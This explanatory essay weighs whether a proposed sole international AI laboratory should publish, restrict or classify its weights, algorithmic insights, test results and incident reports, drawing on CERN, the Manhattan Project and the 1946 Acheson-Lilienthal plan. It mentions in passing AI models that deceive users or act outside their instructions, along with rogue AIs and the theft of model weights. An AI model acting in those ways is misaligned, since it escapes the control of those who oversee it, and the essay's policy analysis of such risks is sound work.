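# Should a sole international AI laboratory publish or classify its research?

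## What would a sole international AI laboratory do, and what could it publish?

A sole international AI laboratory is a proposed institution that many states would jointly own and run, and that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A treaty would found it and forbid everyone else, including companies and governments, from training AI models beyond a certain size. No such laboratory exists. Researchers and campaigners have been drafting versions since 2023, mostly because they fear that rival companies and countries will neglect safety while they race each other. The drafts go into some detail about chips, inspectors and voting shares, but say less about which findings the laboratory would publish, which it would show only to its member states (those that have joined the treaty), and which it would keep secret by law.

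The ban needs a limit that inspectors can measure, and most drafts base it on the amount of computing used to train a model. Training involves an enormous number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers count these floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run outside the sole laboratory is illegal. Computing is a practical measure because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. However, it is only a proxy for the finished model's capabilities, which are what people worry about.

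The main early proposal for such a laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. It suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, chosen with the leading models of 2023 in mind. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would block any job above that threshold. Member states would check each other's enforcement, and would refuse to export advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or spot fraud, would stay legal everywhere.

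The laboratory would work slowly by design. Staff would start with models about as capable as those that already exist and try to rebuild them in forms that people can understand and keep within known limits. They would move to something more capable only after proving the last step safe, and otherwise would stop and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would therefore do both capability research and safety research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing. Safety research aims to make them reliable, controllable and less likely to cause harm. One branch of it, interpretability, studies what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Capability and safety research overlap more than these definitions suggest, which matters when setting different publication rules for them.

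### What would come out of the building

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, is a literature review for AI companies on how widely to share their findings, methods and models. A sole laboratory would have to decide how widely to share all of these, as well as some other kinds of output that a company can more easily treat as private.

The laboratory could publish its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without having trained it. Once the file is public, nobody can undo the release.

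An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes training or running AI more effective. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's authors, contains a legal definition of a very similar concept: an advance in algorithms or techniques that either reduces the computing, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI, or improves what the AI can do. Such an insight may fit on a page. A guard can stop a scientist from taking a disk of weights out of the lab, but can't stop the scientist from remembering the insight after leaving.

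Safety and interpretability results are also methods and findings, and they spread just as easily. A typical result might be a technique for keeping a model within set limits, or evidence about which of its internal computations lead it to deceive a user.

Test results record what a particular model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti points out that developers know roughly how much stronger a model will get with more computing, but can't predict when it will gain a specific ability, such as writing software as well as a person. They have to build the model and test it to find out. If a sole laboratory held all the frontier models, only its staff would learn the results. Outsiders would want these results more than almost anything else the laboratory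 produced, and so would thieves, who could use them to choose which model to steal.

Incident reports describe failures such as a model acting outside its instructions, a break-in, or a manager's false statement about who had access to what. Miles Brundage, who formerly headed policy research at the AI company OpenAI and now favours a joint international project, emphasises these reports in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. In that project, investigators would establish whether each security or integrity failure came from poor communication or an intent to deceive, and leaders who deserved it would lose their posts. Brundage wants the world to have high confidence that staff who knew better would quickly disprove a false claim by the project's leaders. The world would probably lack that confidence if the project kept the investigators' reports internal.

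Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first results to be discoveries in other sciences. MAGIC could begin with narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and apply them to problems such as cancer. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so MAGIC could share each one with every member state, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect would give states a reason to join. Before sharing a discovery, MAGIC would have to verify that it posed no safety risk.

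The condition exists because nearly everything on this list is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Miotti gives the example of a much stronger AlphaFold that covered most of chemistry and biology. It would have no aims of its own and would threaten nobody by itself, but in the wrong hands it could help to design new pathogens. A related term, information hazard, means a risk that arises from spreading true information, including when no dangerous object is transferred. For example, publishing that a certain training method works, when most people had assumed it would fail, can be an information hazard even if the author leaves out every detail.

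### Degrees of disclosure

A laboratory has a range of options from full publication to classification. Full publication includes the methods, data and code that other scientists need to check the work. The laboratory may publish the same material after a delay, for instance to give others time to repair a weakness that the paper describes. It may announce a result but withhold the method, so the public learns what now exists and imitators learn only that success is possible. With members-only release, it shares a result with member states but not with the public. Classification is a legal restriction on who may see information, backed by penalties. MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements that carried the threat of prison. An international body has no prisons, so member states would have to write the threat into their own criminal law and enforce it against their own citizens.

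The sole laboratory could also keep a model's weights private and still let outsiders study the model. Brundage suggests doing this for interpretability. Researchers in that field now either work on openly released models, which lag somewhat behind the best, or take a job at a company that has the best. A joint project could let the world's scientists examine its strongest models through specially built software interfaces, or invite them to work on site. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that a "CERN for AI" might similarly broker access to companies' models so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness. The name comes from the European particle-physics laboratory, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results.

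Classification differs from commercial secrecy. A firm keeps a method secret so that competitors cannot copy it. It relies on contracts and trade-secret law, and can publish whenever that is more profitable. Classification protects a state's security, and the scientist who made the discovery has no right to waive it. MAGIC would use a commercial tool, the non-compete clause, to keep its former scientists out of similar AI projects elsewhere, but its purpose would be to stop knowledge from spreading, not to protect profits.

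The other confusion is between secrecy and protecting the weights from theft, and Brundage explains it most clearly. Protecting the weights does require keeping them secret, since they are a list of numbers and anyone who reads the list has them. But a sole laboratory could publish every paper its staff wrote while keeping the weights on machines with no internet connection. It could also classify every paper and still lose the weights through a bribed technician. The need to protect the weights is therefore not, by itself, a reason to classify the research, though proposals often argue for both in the same paragraph.

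### What a monopoly changes

AI companies now keep secrets both to prevent theft and, as Brundage observes, to stay ahead of each other. A treaty that outlaws competitors would remove most of the second motive, though how much depends on who profits from the project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, uses the satellite consortium Intelsat as its model. It proposes that member states and private companies buy equity in the project and share its profits, and that the project own all the intellectual property. An institution with shareholders has a reason to withhold a valuable method even where release would harm no one. MAGIC, which promises to spread its benefits equally and has no investors, would have much less reason to do so.

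The security motive remains and arguably gets stronger. A thief who steals from the sole laboratory gets something that nobody else may lawfully make, whereas if there were several rival companies, the others might have it within the year anyway. Published methods could also weaken the ban, because more efficient methods would let developers do more with training runs below the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

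The loss of outside replication deserves more attention than the proposals give it. When a company today reports a surprising result about a large model, a rival with similar hardware can try to reproduce it. Under the treaty, no one outside the sole laboratory could legally repeat a result that took a training run above the threshold, however full the published account. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safety research to continue elsewhere, on problems such as interpretability and mathematical proofs that a system will stay within bounds. In some versions of MAGIC, a "compute bank" would also lend outsiders computing power over the network. But these outsiders would be working with their own smaller models, and would depend on the sole laboratory to tell them whether their conclusions held at full size.

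The same paper acknowledges that centralising safety research could make it inefficient, and that a variety of groups and approaches would likely make faster progress. As a fallback, it proposes a less secure network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would restore a form of replication within the monopoly, but only if the laboratories could read one another's results. Security staff might prevent that, and MAGIC's scientists would in any case work in compartments.

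### Which proposals include a monopoly

MAGIC includes a sole international laboratory. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti directs, includes one for the riskiest permitted work. Its first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. Under the international system that follows, a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would do more advanced AI research than private companies could lawfully do. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, states could permit very high-risk AI to be developed and run only within an international joint laboratory. They would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, even in the joint laboratory, until sufficient safety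 measures existed.

Forethought's version comes close to a monopoly. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, but the project could approve exceptions above its threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's. Non-member countries that trained such models would lose AI-related trade. The later *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that an international organisation gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few secure facilities, while individual states keep the means to intervene against it. Stricter drafts restrict the research itself. They include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and the related *Article VIII*, which covers improvements in the capability or efficiency of frontier models.

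The other proposals do not involve a monopoly. Brundage's project would grow until it led the field by a wide margin, and would rely on that lead rather than a legal ban on others. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, is a plan for countries other than the United States and China to pool money, data and people to build frontier AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution. Under all of these plans, competitors would remain, and so would the competitive reasons for secrecy. Their ideas about openness therefore need some adapting before they apply to a sole laboratory.

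### What the proposals would do about publication

Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that MAGIC should vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with other researchers, "including those from signatory countries". They reach this conclusion from an example in which MAGIC's researchers, while trying to make AI easier to understand, find a way to get the same performance from a smaller opaque model. Inside MAGIC, this would improve safety because less of the system would be opaque. But someone elsewhere could apply the same technique to the largest model available and get a much more capable one. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would do the vetting, what test they would apply, or how a member state could object.

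This is in tension with the promise to share breakthroughs with all members, and the paper acknowledges that inclusion may trade off directly against security. It proposes that as many states as possible join the ban, while a much smaller group of people, chosen for expertise and cleared by security checks, takes part in the most advanced research. In its view, states would join anyway for the economic benefits and the greater safety. As evidence that large secrets can be kept, it cites the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But that was one country's project in wartime, so it is weak evidence about scientists from dozens of countries in peacetime.

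Miotti reaches a similar conclusion about GUARD. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked what a country such as Nigeria could expect to receive if most of the joint laboratory's advances turned out to be dual-use. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even after researchers had learned to control AI. GUARD would therefore release only research that it had proven safe, and could share some of it more narrowly, for example with only the governments of participating countries. This members-only release becomes less secure as more states join the treaty, yet the ban works best if nearly every state joins. A document sent to all member governments would then reach well over a hundred of them, including some with poor security or other loyalties. Members-only release would then protect a secret little better than delayed publication would, unless some members had more access than others.

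Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, proposes two streams of research with different purposes, one open and one classified, in a submission to an American government advisory committee (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Academic laboratories would do open research on AI safety and on ways to govern AI. A separate network of laboratories would prepare countermeasures against rogue AIs, which someone might build on purpose or lose control of by accident. This work would be classified and "shared only within the network". The network's laboratories would be non-profit, independent and mostly government-funded, and would run much like academic ones apart from the secrecy. They would work closely with the national security services of a coalition of democracies, perhaps the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia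 and New Zealand).

Bengio favours a network of laboratories over a sole one. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* gives avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentrations of power as main reasons, and Bengio published the full argument as *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). The statement to the committee adds that several laboratories in several countries would bring more scientific diversity and would better survive a decline of democracy in one of them. The two streams could still exist inside one institution, but it would be hard to decide where some projects belong. A defence against a hostile AI is largely another AI that is powerful and trustworthy. Bengio's *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) would classify the design of "aligned AI systems", meaning systems that reliably do what people intend, when they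 are built to protect against bad actors and uncontrolled AI. Most researchers would call that safety research, so the plan would keep some of the most useful safety work secret because of its purpose.

Brundage starts instead from the view that the project "should not be overly secretive". One reason is that a defence that works only while it is secret is usually a bad one, and a project that hid its security designs would miss criticism that might improve them. The other is that outsiders could take a secret project for an attempt to race ahead, and respond by racing. This second argument is weaker under a working ban, which forbids outsiders from racing, though a government that suspected the sole laboratory of serving its rivals would have a motive to cheat.

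Brundage's sketch also comes closest to treating each kind of output separately. The weights would have the strongest protection available, but outside scientists would get access to the models for interpretability work. The project could release discoveries in other fields for global use from the early stages, partly to stay politically popular while the slow work continued. Experts, governments and the public would openly debate how much risk of catastrophe to accept. The project would distribute weaker versions of the final systems worldwide, perhaps including their weights. Brundage would at least try dividing algorithmic insights among separate teams so that one leaker could reveal only some of them, but worries that this might make outside trust impossible. It would also keep a large share of capability research secret in an otherwise fairly open institution.

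*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution with the same split. One track would work openly with universities and industry, and the other would have in-house teams work closely together, partly to manage security. Two independent expert boards would oversee the institution's mission and its decisions to scale up and deploy systems, with feedback to the public. Membership would begin with EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later entrants could join at lower tiers, which would protect sensitive technology. GUARD's members-only channel seems to need tiers like these. The institution would also earn some of its income from technology licences, so it would not give away all of its methods.

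*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a more recent CIGI paper, compares such a laboratory with a single country's "AGI Manhattan Project". It draws ideas about governance and operating rules from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, and discusses how to protect sensitive information from leaks. The biosafety comparison is also useful for thinking about publication, because these laboratories keep the virus contained but publish most of what they learn about it. In an AI laboratory, the model weights would correspond to the virus. The comparison fails when a paper contains enough for a reader to build a dangerous model, which may happen quite often with algorithmic insights.

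Two of the most concrete texts have no rule on research papers. Under the draft treaty for a compute cap, states would negotiate an international agency to enforce the ban and research how to control highly powerful AI. The treaty would oblige states and civilian developers to report evidence of dangerous AI development and any insights about dangerous capabilities, and it would protect whistleblowers. All of this information would go to governments and trusted international bodies. No article covers what the agency may or must tell the public about its own research.

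Under the plan in Forethought's note, the project would encrypt its models' weights, if technically possible, and give each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Releasing a model's weights publicly would be a major decision, requiring two thirds of the votes and, in the main version of the plan, the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the eight other founders 15 percent between them, together just over two thirds. The list of major decisions also includes deployment, the choice of contractor and the transfer of intellectual property to private companies, but not the publication of scientific papers, test results or incident reports. Anything not on the list needs only a simple majority, so the United States could decide alone which papers, results and reports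 the project published.

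## What do CERN and the Manhattan Project show about openness and secrecy?

Article II of CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It also requires CERN to have nothing to do with work for military requirements, and to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. These requirements are hard to change because an amendment takes effect only after every member state has accepted it in writing.

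### How CERN keeps its work publishable

The two rules support each other. A laboratory can promise to publish everything only if it avoids work that some government would want to keep secret, and a laboratory that must publish is little use to anyone who wants a secret weapon. The theorist John Ellis, of King's College London, describes how CERN avoids military work in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). CERN dropped one possible partner after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles, and a meeting with another ended early when the hosts mentioned their military lasers. Some of CERN's existing partners do have military groups, but a fence across the campus separates them from the civilian scientists, and only the civilians may work with CERN. Ellis concedes that CERN can't easily check whether all of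 its roughly 12,000 outside researchers respect its peaceful mission.

CERN's duty to publish does not extend to its member states. Under Article III, they help to exchange scientific information, but each may withhold anything it considers harmful to its own security. Britain and France have belonged to CERN from the start while running nuclear weapons programmes at home. With a sole AI laboratory, the situation would be nearly reversed. The laboratory would hold the dangerous results, and its members would have less to hide because they would have given up their own most advanced research.

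CERN releases some of its data late and some not at all. The open data policy for experiments at its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons, distinguishes four levels of data (CERN, 2020). Scientific papers are free to read and come with additional data. Simplified data sets are available for teaching. Reconstructed data, in which software has turned the detectors' signals into a usable record of each collision, should start to appear within five years of the end of a run. An experiment may withhold them for longer if its members are still analysing them, and will release the full set only when the collaboration closes. Most of the raw data are never released, because they are too large and complicated for outsiders to use. Even individual members of the collaborations have no general access to them.

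These delays give the people who built the detectors time to understand the data and the first chance to make discoveries from it; they have nothing to do with security. According to the policy, outside users will also lack the "vast amount of tacit knowledge" that the teams have built up over decades of designing and running the equipment. Secret programmes also depend on knowledge that papers don't convey, so a reader can have every paper and still be unable to do what the team does.

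Outsiders can't repeat CERN's LHC experiments because no other machine reaches the same energies, and a sole AI laboratory would have a similar problem. CERN has dealt with this by having two large collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, build different detectors on the same ring and analyse their data separately. Physicists trusted the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 partly because both collaborations found it.

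Participation in CERN has proved less secure than access to its papers. In December 2023 the CERN Council, made up of government representatives, decided not to renew agreements with Russia and Belarus because of the invasion of Ukraine. CERN (2023) announced that it would end relations with institutions in Belarus in June 2024 and in Russia that November, though Russians and Belarusians employed by institutes elsewhere could stay. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the invasion. Around 90 found new posts in Europe or the United States, and roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year. The experiments had already stopped naming Russian institutes on their papers in 2023. The one exception to the break was the Joint Institute for Nuclear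 Research near Moscow, an international organisation with its own agreement, which could continue existing work but start nothing new.

Physicists disagreed about the decision. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, objected to cooperating with institutes that supported the war and worked on military and dual-use projects. Altmann and colleagues reply that they fear excluded scientists may now feel driven towards military research, but they cite no cases. A physicist in Moscow can still read CERN's papers for free. The rule guaranteeing publication therefore survived a war between countries whose scientists worked there, but the access rights that depended on five-year agreements did not. Releasing research only to member states would be exposed to the same politics, and an expelled state would keep whatever it had already learned.

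### What the physicists withheld in 1939 and 1940

Scientists began the secrecy around the atomic bomb before any government project required it. In early 1939, weeks after German chemists reported splitting uranium, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that the process might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, which could make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their neutron measurements private. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published. Others followed, and by the end of the year journals had printed about a hundred papers on fission.

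A second attempt at secrecy went better. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In the spring of 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi measured the absorption of graphite at Columbia University and found it very low. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, so the result meant a reactor was practical. Fermi wanted to publish the figure, but gave way to Szilard and withheld it. That June two physicists in California published their discovery of element 93, which pointed towards plutonium, and British colleagues protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. The journals printed many of these after the war with their original submission dates, so the authors kept the credit.

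In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite's neutron absorption in early 1941 and got a figure that was much too high because his sample contained impurities. The German programme relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers repeatedly attacked. Popular histories often conclude that Fermi's silence kept Germany from building a reactor. They reason that Bothe would have suspected his sample if he had seen the American figure.

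The historian Mark Walker, who worked from the German records, gives a more complicated account. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that boron was contaminating the graphite and told army officials, who judged purification too expensive when heavy water was available from Norway. If Walker is right, Fermi's figure would have corrected a mistake that at least some Germans had already found. In 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and the project stayed small. Withholding the measurement may have delayed a German reactor, but it probably didn't decide whether Germany got a bomb. Szilard could not have known in advance that a rival would get this particular number wrong, and a publication policy should not rely on such luck.

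### Compartments and the exception at Los Alamos

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, replaced voluntary silence with compartmentalization, under which workers were supposed to know only what they needed for their own jobs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that families arrived at Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory in New Mexico, under code names, that the army monitored their communications, and that staff could not discuss their work at home.

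Within Los Alamos, though, scientists could share information more freely than elsewhere in the project. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, argued that the design problems involved too many specialities for scientists to solve them working separately. Groves reluctantly allowed a regular colloquium at which the scientific staff heard about each other's work.

The Manhattan Project's strict compartmentalization also created safety risks. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and found them storing it in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them that water reduces the amount of uranium needed for one. Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to fix the problem, and Feynman later recalled insisting that the plant could not follow the safety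 rules unless its staff understood the reasons for them. An AI laboratory that hid a model's dangerous abilities from the engineers who ran it would risk similar accidents.

The freer exchange also left the project more exposed to espionage, and Klaus Fuchs is the usual example. Fuchs was a German-born physicist and committed communist who had become a British subject. He joined the project as part of the British mission, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that espionage saved it one or two years.

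Tighter compartments would not necessarily have stopped Fuchs. He belonged to the group that worked out implosion, so he would have known the central secret under any rules that let him do his job. Before Los Alamos, he had worked under ordinary compartments in New York and still passed on material about uranium enrichment. The security failure was in vetting, which one government had done on another's behalf. Meanwhile, the project kept its secrets well from its own overseers. Almost no one in Congress knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after becoming president. Stalin's spies had by then been reporting on the project for years.

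On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the army released a 200-page technical history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for bombs, but left out the design of the weapon and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Groves approved it partly as a security measure, because thousands of scientists were about to go home and could now be told to discuss only what was in the report. It also gave voters information they could use in public debate.

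Soviet publishers printed a translation of the Smyth Report within months, in tens of thousands of copies. Partial disclosure can be awkward. The first American printing mentioned that a by-product of fission had "poisoned" the big reactors by absorbing neutrons and nearly stopped them from working. A later American edition dropped the sentence. The Soviet translation restored it, so someone had compared the two editions and could see which fact the Americans regretted releasing.

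### Designing a bomb from the library

Two decades later the American government tested how much protection the remaining secrets gave. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, hired two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to want a bomb. A third physicist joined a year later, and the experiment ended in April 1967 (Wellerstein 2012, *Weekly Document 8*).

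According to the summary report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, the physicists could read only unclassified literature. They could ask the laboratory's staff to carry out experiments, but only using information and techniques from the open literature. The goal was a credible design with a militarily significant yield, and the project excluded engineering and fabrication. The physicists needed security clearances to read their own notes, because American law treats information about nuclear explosives as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

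They produced a credible design for a plutonium implosion bomb in about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2003). This was the harder of the two wartime types to design, and the bomb would have had roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They never built it, and they had help that a poor country might lack, including a major laboratory's computers and staff. They also knew from the start that an atomic bomb works, which had been the Manhattan Project's greatest uncertainty.

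The experiment suggests that secrecy could protect weapon design only for a short time, not that nuclear secrecy is useless, as people often conclude. The report identified two major technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile: making the nuclear material, probably with a plutonium-producing reactor, and designing the weapon. The young physicists solved only the design problem. Wellerstein raises the worry that terrorists could do the same, but they would still need plutonium, which is extremely hard to make or steal.

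### The international monopoly of 1946

American officials had based a plan for international control of atomic energy on this distinction long before the experiment. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to draft it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its main scientific influence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Lilienthal, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is the closest historical precedent for a sole AI laboratory. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material.

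The Authority was meant to abolish atomic weapons, but it would also conduct research on atomic explosives. The consultants reasoned that someone had to decide which activities were dangerous enough to need international ownership, that new discoveries might change the answer, and that only the best-informed organisation in the world could decide correctly. If some other material turned out to be usable in a bomb, the Authority "should be the first to know". They accepted that the research might have useful by-products, but did not give those as its main purpose.

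The consultants wanted nearly all other research to stay outside the Authority. Universities, companies and national laboratories could study radioactive isotopes, run small reactors and look for applications, some of it under licence from the Authority. They warned repeatedly against centralising more than security required. Outside research would also help with enforcement, because the Authority's own scientists would visit these laboratories as colleagues and hear what was going on.

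The plan was meant to work without permanent secrecy. The consultants wanted the world's nations to be "thoroughly informed at all times" about the Authority's operations, with a United Nations body overseeing it much as Congress oversees American agencies. Once the plan was in full operation, they wrote, there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy". They thought the plan could still work then, because nobody could make a bomb from knowledge alone, without uranium or plants. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government that seized the plants on its own territory would alarm all the others, and its neighbours would have similar plants of their own. It would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to matter.

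The United States would give up its secrets in steps. The covering letter by Acheson (1946), which Groves also signed, sets out four:

| When | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| While the United Nations and national legislatures discussed the plan | Enough, mostly theory, to judge whether it could work |
| When the Authority came into existence | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge |
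| When the Authority was ready to run industrial plants | Technology and production know-how |
| When the Authority was ready to study explosives | How to build the bomb |

Acheson's committee tried to estimate how much time the first disclosure would save another country in building a bomb. It judged that a country that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build one in five years might save as much as a year. Over a longer programme, the disclosure would make no appreciable difference. Few recent AI proposals include a similar estimate, though anyone deciding whether to publish needs to know how much time publication would save, for whom, and from what starting point.

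In December 1945 seven senior scientists had sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets into what to release at once, what to release eventually, and what to keep secret until effective international control existed. Lilienthal's consultants compared this list with what foreign delegates would need to know. Much of what the delegates needed was already public or in the immediate-release class, and the rest amounted to about a third of the items marked for eventual release. None of it came from the third class. The consultants argued that delegates could not agree to the plan unless they knew enough to see that nobody was withholding anything important. They added that being too cautious with the Authority itself might prevent it "from ever coming to life".

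Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, changed it before taking it to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) made the research monopoly explicit by giving the Authority the "sole and exclusive right" to study atomic explosives. Nations and their citizens could still do other research under licence. Baruch kept the staged disclosures but made everything after the opening explanation depend on ratification of the treaty. The United States would stop making bombs, and the Authority would get full production know-how, only once an adequate system of control was working. Baruch also added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

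The Soviet Union rejected this. According to an American embassy telegram (Smith, 1946), its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by first banning the weapons and destroying existing ones. The order mattered because, under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists to look for uranium near the beginning, while the United States would have kept its bombs until near the end.

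A better schedule might not have saved the plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Fuchs and others had also already given the Soviet Union much of the information that the United States was offering in stages. That summer Congress passed a law that cut off access to American atomic secrets even for Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

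### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

CERN can publish because its results have little direct military use. Knowing the mass of the Higgs boson does not help an army, or a company trying to overtake a competitor. Some of a sole AI laboratory's results would be similar, such as discoveries in astronomy or mathematical proofs with no bearing on security. But methods for building stronger AI would be immediately useful to anyone with enough chips. Even if a treaty forbade the laboratory to work on weapons, as Article II of CERN's convention does, its models might still be able to break into computer networks. The laboratory could adopt CERN's duty to publish, but some of its results would be unsafe to release.

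CERN's practical arrangements transfer more easily to an AI laboratory. Both CERN and a sole AI laboratory need equipment that no outsider can duplicate, so separate teams inside the laboratory could check each other's results, as ATLAS and CMS do at CERN. A fixed date for releasing data, with stated grounds for delay, would also suit AI research that is only temporarily sensitive.

The 1946 planners could consider ending secrecy because the Authority would control something scarce. The obvious equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips. The comparison partly holds, but the 1946 plan had three advantages that an AI treaty would lack.

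Mining uranium without the Authority would have been illegal for any purpose, so inspectors who found a mine would not have had to ask what it was for. Lilienthal's group considered this one of the plan's great strengths. Most proposed AI treaties would leave large data centres legal and forbid only some of their uses, which is much harder to police. Chatham House points out that computing hardware is modular, so an AI facility can grow much faster than a particle accelerator.

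Published research also did less to reduce the need for uranium than it does to reduce the need for computing. Clever designs need less uranium, but a bomb still takes kilograms of it, and obtaining that much remains the main difficulty. Computing is a less dependable barrier, so MAGIC's threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

The biggest difference is that a trained model can be copied. After Fuchs described the bomb to the Soviet Union, the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium to make one. A thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did. AI Frontiers notes that the weights may take up terabytes but would be trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access. A model in public use can also leak through its answers, since a rival can train a smaller model to imitate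 them. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger than the case for guarding any document at Los Alamos.

Protecting the weights doesn't require the whole laboratory to live under Los Alamos's rules, however. Sella Nevo, who led a report on securing model weights for the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI laboratory needs no direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. The strictest rules could apply to a small group, while everyone else talked freely about methods and results. This resembles Oppenheimer's bargain with Groves, except that less would have to be kept secret.

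Vetting researchers would be harder than it was in 1943. AI Frontiers cites one count in which nearly half of the most talented AI researchers are originally from China, which would make background checks difficult for an American project. A sole laboratory with China as a member could ask Beijing to vet Chinese citizens and Washington to vet Americans, but each government would then rely on the other's checks, as the United States relied on Britain's vetting of Fuchs.

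Secrecy would also have to last much longer. The American monopoly on the bomb ended four years after Hiroshima, and after about twenty years three beginners could work out the basic design. ControlAI's plan would delay superintelligence for twenty years, and other proposed bans have no end date. For most of that time, the sole laboratory would have to assume that determined outsiders could work out or steal much of what it knew, and that only their lack of computing power would stop them from using it.

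## Would publishing capability research undermine the laboratory's monopoly?

Publishing capability research could weaken the treaty's limit on computing, because a better method lets a developer reach the same result with less computing. Suppose the sole laboratory discovers a way to train models with a third of the usual computing, and publishes it. Engineers elsewhere use the method in their own, smaller training runs. An ability that used to need three times the permitted computing now needs only the permitted amount. The engineers have bought no new chips, so inspectors have nothing unusual to find. After a few more papers like this, a run below the compute threshold could produce the kind of model the treaty's drafters meant to prevent.

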